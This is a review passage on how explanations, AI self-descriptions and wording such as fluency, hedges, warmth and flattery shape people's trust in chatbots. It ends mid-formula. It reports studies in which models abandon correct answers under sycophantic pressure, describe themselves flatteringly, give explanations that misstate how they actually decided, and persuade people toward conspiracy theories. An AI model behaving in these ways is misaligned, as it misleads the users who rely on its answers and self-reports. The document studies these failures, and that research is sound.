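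Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Quiz players can check such an explanation quickly because the clues are in front of them. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random and acknowledge that their study can't establish causation. A system may cite clues more often on questions it is more likely to answer correctly, in which case teams would have good reason to adopt its answers more often regardless of the explanation.

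Explanations also seem to have played a small part in the teams' decisions. An observer recorded why teams changed their answers. Of the 307 cases where teams did not simply adopt an answer that both AI systems gave, the observer attributed about 75% to the players' own knowledge and 10% to the explanations.

The researchers also compared which features of explanations predicted right answers and which predicted the answers teams chose. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of a right answer. Teams' choices were more closely associated with superficial features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the six strongest predictors of both. People could therefore come to trust a chatbot more because it quotes the question, even if its reasoning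 is no better.

### Warning people about a system's limits

If people cannot check individual answers, a general warning might still make them more cautious. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, people judged 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this type of image was to the program, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

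On the six benchmarks, the warning's effect on calibration depended on the measure and appeared only in comparison with some of the groups. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference. People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% to 33% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case judgements were, while the introduction explained about 3%. But most of the benchmarks differed between the sets, so calibration would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same ratings. The gap was much smaller for the ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction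 about 5%.

The study also did not measure whether people could identify the program's wrong predictions. The map probably would not have helped most of them do this. It shows which part of a mole the program based its prediction on, but someone without medical training cannot tell whether that part looks malignant.

### How well the cost of checking explains the results

The effort required for checking can account for much of the difference between these experiments. Highlighted words save little work when the whole review takes seconds to read, and checking an argument about a logic question can take as long as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest both as reasons why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. By contrast, a link to a good source saves people from searching for one, and quiz players can compare a cited clue with what they already know.

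However, such reasons are easy to find after seeing the results. Whenever an explanation fails to help, someone can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to check. A fair test would measure in advance how much effort it takes to solve the task and to check the explanation.

A check has to catch errors as well as be easy to do. In the maze studies, every wrong path crossed a wall, so following the path exposed every mistake. Looking for contradictions in Theta's explanations would have exposed only three of the 12 wrong answers. If a model is right half the time and a quarter of its wrong answers come with a contradiction, finding no contradiction raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 57%. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make this check even less useful.

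If a check never rejects a right answer, its value to the tenant is roughly

chance that the answer is wrong × share of errors the check catches × cost of acting on an error

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a mistake would cost the user £200. Opening a link to official guidance, which would catch 90% of errors, would save her an average of £18 per answer. Looking for contradictions, which would catch 25%, would save her £5. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, opening the link would save her £1.80, and she might reasonably stop doing it. She would then accept a larger share of the chatbot's wrong answers, although she would see far fewer of them.

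Explanations increased people's acceptance of wrong answers in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The effort of checking does not explain this increase. If people simply ignored an explanation that was hard to check, they should accept wrong answers as often as they would without it, as happened with the written directions in the maze studies. A list of turns does little to persuade, but a paragraph of plausible facts can make an answer seem well supported even to someone who checks none of them.

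Some critics want to replace explanations with direct checks of a system's output. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They mainly criticize after-the-fact explanations of how a complex model works. This criticism applies less to a highlighted path or a link to the relevant law, because these help people check the answer itself.

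The housing charity could use its own questions to test whether explanations help mainly when they make answers easy to check. Before the main experiment, it could time some tenants answering the questions unaided and others checking the chatbot's answers using its explanations, and record how many errors the second group caught. It could then randomly show new tenants answers with or without explanations and ask them to forecast how likely each answer was to be right. If the idea is correct, explanations should improve the AUC mainly on questions where checking was quick and caught most errors. If forecasts rise just as much on the other questions but the AUC doesn't improve, the explanations are persuading tenants without helping them judge the answers.

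## Whether a model's account of itself helps people predict it

People can also use a chatbot's reasons to predict how it will answer other questions. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant her notice period and explains that it depends on when the tenancy began. She will expect a different answer for a neighbour who moved in ten years earlier. If the chatbot gives the same answer for the neighbour, its explanation has misled the tenant about how it answers, even if its account of the law was true.

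Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs. They test whether a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer, improves those predictions. An explanation is "faithful" if it matches the process that produced the answer. A full list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the model's outputs. An unfaithful explanation could still help if it mentions facts that will also affect the next answer.

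### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two ways to test whether an explanation helps people predict a model. In forward simulation, a person sees a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. The prediction is too easy if the explanation gives the answer away. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts how the model would answer a changed version of the question.

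Hase and Bansal ran counterfactual tests with people in 2020, using explanations that separate algorithms produced for small classifiers. Only one of the five methods clearly improved people's predictions, by 9.5 percentage points (margin of error 8.6). With five methods tested, that result could easily be luck. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

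Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models' own explanations. One item went as follows:

1. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca.
2. GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork.
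3. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes again if asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
4. GPT-4 answered no.

The researchers define an explanation's "precision" as the share of follow-up questions on which people's expectations match the model's actual answers. They count only questions for which the explanation implies an answer, about 59% of the follow-ups they generated for a set of general-knowledge questions. On these, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. When the researchers made models justify answers the models had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

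Readers could not tell how precise an explanation was from how convincing they found it. The correlation between precision and people's ratings of an explanation's logic and factual accuracy was about 0.02, while the correlation between different people's ratings of the same explanation was about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

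Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% does not show that the explanations helped. On yes-or-no questions, random guesses are right half the time, and someone who expects the model to repeat its first answer may be right more often.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison in January 2026. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, and selected 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Each question had seven changed versions. Three language models wrote one version each, and the other four versions were made by set rules, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, and predicted GPT-4's new answer. In the second phase, they also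 saw an explanation by GPT-4. The researchers scored 100 predictions of each kind in each phase.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
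| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity or strength adjusted | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer. The average rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38. If the scale ran evenly from 50% (a coin toss) at 1 to 100% at 5, their confidence rose from about 78% to 92% while their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%. Participants may not have used the scale that way, but on any plausible reading their confidence grew much more than their accuracy.

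According to the paper's abstract, self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". This is too strong for humans. Their accuracy fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another, and their overall gain of 2 points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.6 points if the predictions were independent. The paper's results section describes the improvements as "modest and uneven".

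The abstract's description better fits the "LLM judges", two language models that did the same task as the participants. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by an average of about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 48% to 81%, largely because it declined less often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the reported gain. The model judge's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its results don't reliably show how much explanations help people.

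Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also determined the answer to the changed question, but often it concerned something else. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation relied on all conditions aligning, while the new question changed one of them. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. When the change was trivial, people already predicted well by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer.

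The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit, or a small harm, for any one kind of question. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, and no control group did this twice, so practice could account for some of the rise in both accuracy and confidence. GPT-4, from 2023, is far weaker than the models of late 2026, whose explanations may be more useful for predicting their behaviour.

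### A more favourable result with newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the start of that year. The models made yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a job, and explained each one. The researchers then looked for a similar case in the same dataset, usually differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted the first model's judgement on the similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original case.

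Their measure, "normalized simulatability gain", is the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. This increase of 9.55 percentage points is about 35% of the 27.5 points needed for perfect accuracy, a share called the normalized gain. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The smallest models tended to do worst, but among the leading companies' models there was no clear trend with size.

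Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. The two most accurate predictors improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People might not share the predictors' bias, and a person who already predicts a model well has less to gain from its explanations.

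Some explanations would lead people to predict the wrong choice. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which the stated principle does not explain.

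Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading companies' models and in up to 15% for the smallest models. The label is somewhat unfair because it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

### Knowledge of the model or knowledge of the question

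An explanation could improve predictions without containing any information about the model that wrote it. For example, mentioning that chest pain during exercise is a warning sign could help a reader predict any competent model's diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. If explanations helped only by supplying sensible reasons, the replacements should have worked as well as the originals.

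Replacement explanations worked almost as well as a model's own. For the three GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with replacements. The difference was smaller for the other four families, at 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, but statistically significant in all five. Replacements therefore achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own explanations. Using a model's own explanation instead of a replacement added at most about one correct prediction per hundred.

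In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed several factors, including low pay and a junior position. The researchers then described a similar employee who had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer about the second employee when they read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's. An observer who saw only the first answers could not have known that the models weighted time at the company differently.

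Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning that a model writes privately before answering, but the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had a small advantage. However, a model could produce this result without observing its own workings. If training gave it a strong association between short service and leaving, that association could shape both its answer and its explanation.

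Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that most of the benefit carried over between models. They gave three small models questions about short passages and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to another question on the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while short justifications written afterwards raised them by only 3 to 4. But reasoning from one of the models, Llama 3, added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's own answers and still added about 18 when it predicted the other two models' answers.

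This large benefit may be partly an artefact. In an example from the paper, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its reasoning that the passage did not mention such an office, so GPT-5 mini had little left to work out. Other studies found no advantage for reasoning written before the answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between it and a justification written afterwards, and Mayne and colleagues found that the private reasoning of the Qwen 3 models was less helpful than the explanations they gave users, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long.

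### When models describe themselves in general

A model can give reasons for a single answer, or it can describe its behaviour in general, as in "I rarely give in when users object". *Strangers to Themselves* tested general descriptions in September 2026. The researchers measured nine models, three of them in two settings, on nine tests of behaviour. One test measured how often a model answered correctly in each academic subject. Another measured how often, in each subject, it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers then asked the model to estimate these rates, for example in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer.

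They scored the estimates by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they show no overall tendency to rise or fall with them. The table shows the average correlation across the tests and, separately, the correlation for accuracy by subject.

| Basis for the prediction | Average over the tests | Accuracy by subject |
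|---|---|---|
| Model estimates its own rates from a general description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model estimates the rates of AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model sees its own past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Another model sees the same past results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Model sees the exact questions but estimates for AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
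| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The general self-descriptions were almost useless for predicting where a behaviour would be more or less common. Past results helped, but an outside model predicted better from them than the model they described. On average, asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The best predictor was the average of how other models had behaved.

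Models' self-descriptions were also flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3, for instance, estimated that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, although it sometimes did. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not measurably better at describing themselves, but the study's measurement was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

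The researchers were also able to train models to predict some of their own behaviour. But the training changed that behaviour, so a trained model's description of itself partly matched how it had behaved before the training.

### Why the findings are compatible

The favourable and unfavourable results come from different tasks. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, a model gave reasons for its answer about a particular patient or employee, and the predictors applied those reasons to a very similar case. The benefit shrank as the cases became less similar. In *Strangers to Themselves*, a model had to summarise what it would do across many situations. The paper suggests that a model computes what it needs for one answer while producing that answer, but never computes its overall rate of doing something, so it has no such rate to report.

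The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that most of the information a model could supply would have been equally useful for predicting other models. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a small part is specific to the model, while *Strangers to Themselves* emphasises how small that part is.

Language models, not people, made all the predictions in both studies, and they can compare a long explanation with a new case without getting tired or bored. Hong and Roth's January experiment did test people, and found that their confidence rose far more than their accuracy. But the answers to its changed questions were also harder to predict from an explanation. Mayne and colleagues object to follow-up questions that depend on a model's other beliefs. For example, a model might explain how it compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and then be asked whether a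 pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal what the model believes about the bill. People might gain more from explanations of closely matched cases, such as two tenancies that differ only in their start date.

The housing charity could test whether explanations help tenants predict the chatbot by showing them its answer to one case and asking them to forecast its answer to a similar one. A random third would see only the answer, a third would also see the chatbot's own explanation, and a third would also see another chatbot's explanation of the same answer. If both groups with explanations forecast better than the first group, explanations help. If tenants given the chatbot's own explanation forecast better than those given the other chatbot's, they are learning something about this particular chatbot.

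### Asking a chatbot how reliable it is

When the tenant asks the chatbot how reliable it is on tenancy law, she is asking for a general self-description. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' estimates of their own accuracy were only 8 percentage points too low on average. But the estimates had a correlation of just 0.06 with actual accuracy, so they gave almost no indication of which subjects a model was weak in. If the chatbot tells her that it is better at tenancy law than at tax, she has little reason to believe it.

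Published test results for other chatbots would be a better guide to a model's performance than the model's account of itself, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. They can also make similar specific mistakes, as Full Fact found with rules that differ between the UK's nations.

The tenant can learn more by asking the chatbot to explain a particular answer. If it says the notice period depends on when the tenancy began, she can open a new conversation, change only that date, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A mismatch shows that she cannot rely on the stated reason to predict the chatbot's answers. A match is weaker evidence, since most of GPT-4's explanations passed this kind of test in 2023. It also shows only that the chatbot is consistent, and the chatbot may be applying the wrong rule both times.

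## How fluent, confident and friendly wording changes trust

The tenant responds to how a chatbot words its answer, as well as to the answer and its reasons. The chatbot could state the notice period curtly or in a smooth paragraph, and it could begin with "I'm not sure, but" or by praising her question. The wording doesn't change whether the notice period is correct, but people trust some versions more than others.

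Most experiments on wording measured how people rated the chatbot or whether they believed a particular statement. Few measured people's predictions of how well the chatbot would perform. Ratings can show that wording changes how people see the chatbot, but not whether it makes their view less accurate.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean the ease with which someone takes in a piece of information. It can affect belief in four steps:

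1. A statement is easy to read, perhaps because it is familiar, simply worded or clearly printed.
2. The reader feels this ease but does not notice what caused it.
3. The reader has to decide whether the statement is true and has little else to go on.
4. The reader takes the feeling of ease as a sign that the statement is true.

In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed on a white background in colours that were easy or harder to read, and asked whether each one was true. People judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The experiment measured belief in each statement, and the print colour gave no information about whether it was true.

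Outside the laboratory, ease of reading can be a useful cue. People usually hear a true statement more often than any one of its false alternatives, so the true one feels more familiar. People who know a subject also tend to explain it more smoothly than people who are guessing. The value of any such cue depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

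Suppose a human adviser is right 80% of the time and speaks smoothly when giving 90% of her right answers but only 45% of her wrong ones. Smooth speech then doubles the odds that her answer is right, from 4:1 to 8:1, which is an 89% chance. A chatbot might also be right 80% of the time but write smoothly in 99% of its answers, right or wrong, so a smooth answer from it still has only an 80% chance of being right. A user who trusts the chatbot's smooth answers as much as the adviser's will overestimate the reliability of nearly every answer by 9 percentage points and will be no better at finding the errors. In the essay *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) counts this "truth effect" among the reasons language models can seem designed to deceive.

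### Fluent errors and curt correct answers

According to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page from Radboud University in the Netherlands, communication scientists there found that people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as credible as a curt one that gave correct answers. The ratings did not measure how often people expected each chatbot to be right.

The two systems differ in both fluency and accuracy, so equal ratings mean that the effects of these differences roughly cancelled out, not that people missed the errors. For example, suppose a curt, correct chatbot scores 4 out of 7, fluent language adds a point, and errors take a point away. A fluent chatbot with errors then also scores 4, even though people noticed the errors. If they hadn't, it would have scored 5. A tenant who doesn't know the law is unlikely to notice the errors, so she might rate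 the fluent chatbot higher than the correct one.

### Conversational style and false health advice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to believe false health advice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes their experiment, which appeared in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and received a false answer. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

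The answer came in either a more or a less conversational style. Liao and Sundar also varied what participants could do to check it:

- a small icon warned that the information might be incorrect;
- a button offered a check, and participants could ignore it;
- a button ran a check, and participants had to click it to continue;
- there was no warning or button.

Participants who got a more conversational answer found the information more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that such a reply seems tailored to the person's question.

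The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked one of the buttons, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so comparing them with people who don't check can exaggerate the effect of checking. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone assigned to it had to click. The fair comparison is between that whole group and the group with no button, but McVerry does not give figures for it.

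Because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, so a button that made people doubt everything would have done as well as one that helped them recognise false claims. Testing only false answers also limits what can be concluded about style. If conversational wording also makes people believe true health advice, it could do some good when the chatbot is usually right, as persuasive explanations can. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found one piece of false advice, and their participants' forecasts of the assistant's general accuracy might have changed less.

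### Warmth and the decision to check

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues included both right and wrong answers. Half of the participants saw the answers in a neutral style, and the others saw them rewritten in a warm style, with the opening "Amazing question!", emotional words, emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the experiment compared two chatbots that both seemed friendly.

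Yazan and colleagues measured whether people chose the chatbot's answer and whether they answered correctly, so their main results concern reliance.

| Chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth on agreement (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Right | +0.66 | 0.057 |
| All answers | +0.47 | 0.077 |

These estimates imply that someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one when it is wrong and a 66% chance when it is right. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the two effects are almost the same size, so the data fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people somewhat more willing to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. The combined result for all answers is also consistent with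 warmth having no effect.

Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so accuracy would not fall if someone switched from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer. The estimates also adjust for how confident people felt and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer, so warmth may have changed the ratings, and adjusting for them could hide or distort part of warmth's effect.

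People's ratings of how hard each question was for the chatbot are the closest thing in the study to a forecast. These ratings predicted people's choices better than any other factor, including whether the chatbot was right. But people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its right answers about as often as its wrong ones, which suggests that they had a poor sense of its limits. Some may have rejected the answer first and then decided that the question must have been difficult.

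Of the 199 participants, 82 checked ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who visited more of these websites were not significantly more accurate, but those who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or search engines' AI summaries, did better. The questions may explain this, because Yazan and colleagues chose ones on which web sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. An ordinary search would probably help more on a question with a clear official answer.

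Polite wording can help people catch errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot whose politeness varied. Those with a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting its false answers. Most research on tone does not measure this ability to tell false answers from true ones, called discrimination. Politeness also differs from the enthusiasm that Yazan and colleagues studied, since a polite answer needs no emojis or praise. By contrast, Yazan and colleagues describe earlier work by Takayanagi and others in which people trusted an extroverted financial chatbot more, although its guidance was worse.

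### Saying "I'm not sure"

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and others tested how an AI system's expressions of doubt affect trust. They had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people reported less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants could also look things up elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues note that those with AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

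People react strongly to small differences in such phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced in different ways:

| Wording | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

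Reliance on answers introduced with "pretty sure" and "quite sure" differed by 40 points, though a writer might use the two phrases interchangeably. "I'm not sure" was the most common expression of doubt in the chat models' own output, and here it led people to discard almost every answer it introduced. That could be a mistake, since an answer worded with doubt may still be the best one available. The figures record only whether people relied on the answers, so they do not show how likely people thought the answers were to be correct.

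Hedging, like fluency, helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it varies with accuracy. Hedges help only if they appear in a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 tenancy questions right and hedges on 15 of its answers. If 12 of the hedged answers are right, then hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time, and the hedges don't help a tenant decide which answers to trust.

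| Where the 15 hedges fall | Hedged answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| On 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones | 33% | 88% |
| On 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones | 80% | 80% |

With the first pattern, a tenant who gives hedged answers a 33% chance of being right and the others 88% has a Brier score of 0.122, which is better than the 0.16 she would have scored by giving every answer 80%. With the second pattern, the hedges carry no information and the same forecasts score 0.198, so she would have done better to ignore the hedges. Steyvers and colleagues found that people's forecasts improved when a model's wording matched its internal confidence, which is an example of the first pattern.

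A hedge on every answer, such as a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, cannot improve discrimination, but it can improve calibration if people start out overconfident. A tenant who gives every answer a 95% chance of being right has a Brier score of 0.18, and lowering every forecast to 80% would improve it to 0.16. The notice only helps if it changes her estimates, however, and the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not reduce trust. When a chatbot is very accurate, a blanket warning can also be harmful because it gives people a reason to reject answers that are nearly always right.

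### Agreement and flattery

Researchers call a chatbot "sycophantic" if it agrees with or flatters users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy makes people trust a chatbot more.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from an online forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. The forum's readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either agreed with that judgment or took the person's side. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

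| Difference with the flattering model | Read a reply | Held a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Quality of its response (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.03 |

People rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model was, as a measure of trust in its ability. Flattery raised these ratings as well as making the model more likeable. In the first experiment this looks like a mistake, because the flattering reply contradicted the forum's verdict, which is the closest thing to a right answer in such disputes. The second experiment had no verdict to compare the reply with. People did not predict in either experiment how good the model's advice would be on another matter.

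People also did not seem to recognise the flattery, as they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the other model. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone separately by rewriting some replies to sound like a close friend. The friendly tone did not affect how far people thought they were in the right, although it changed some of their ratings of the model.

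These experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that found the user at fault, so the difference could come from people disliking criticism as much as from their liking praise. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included the model's default behaviour. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions and first measured how each one behaved.

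| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after a user repeatedly objected | Told both sides of a dispute they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Default | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly flattering | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly flattering | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The versions had about the same knowledge, but the flattering ones gave up correct answers more readily under pressure. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the default version and 3.73 for the accuracy-first one. The two flattering versions did not differ significantly from the default in trust, respect or satisfaction.

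Extra flattery therefore raised trust little or not at all, while independent judgement reduced it somewhat. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit from flattery. The default version was also already agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would have been neutral. Naveed and Fain did not separate disagreement from tone, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its independence.

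Participants did not see any of the versions fail a factual test, and questions about a four-day week have no agreed answer, so their ratings may have fairly reflected the conversations they had. It would be a mistake, though, for someone to later take a pleasant discussion of working hours as evidence that a chatbot would stand by a correct answer about their tenancy. The strongly flattering version almost never stood by its correct answers, yet participants did not trust it significantly less than the default.

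Open grovelling may reduce trust. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people how sycophantic a chatbot seemed and compared their answers with other ratings, including trust. People trusted the chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, while trust was unrelated to how uncritically it seemed to agree. These are correlations between opinions about the same chatbot, so they do not show what caused the trust, but they fit the idea that flattery works best when people do not see it as flattery.

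However, warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Its measures were similar to those of Cheng and colleagues, including trust in the chatbot and people's belief that they were in the right. Someone can apparently think less of a chatbot and still be persuaded by it, so a fall in trust ratings is weak evidence that a warning has protected anyone.

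A model can also gain trust by misleading people who have not taken a side. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed language models to argue either for the theory or against it, and the models moved people's beliefs in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

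To test whether she can rely on a chatbot's agreement, the tenant can use paired disputes, as Naveed and Fain did. If the chatbot tells her that her landlord is in the wrong, she can open a new conversation and describe the same facts as the landlord would. If it then sides with the landlord, its first verdict depended on who was asking, and she should disregard it.

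## Predicting behaviour that the conversation did not show

Suppose a tenant has asked a chatbot two questions about deposits and found both answers correct. She now wants to ask about a rent increase, and later she may let the chatbot negotiate with her landlord by email. She has not seen it do either, so she has to generalise from the two answers about deposits. Even a long conversation shows only a tiny part of what a chatbot can do, so people form most of their expectations of it by generalising in this way.

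### Generalising from one answer to another question

Vafa and colleagues call the way people make these inferences the "human generalization function". They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

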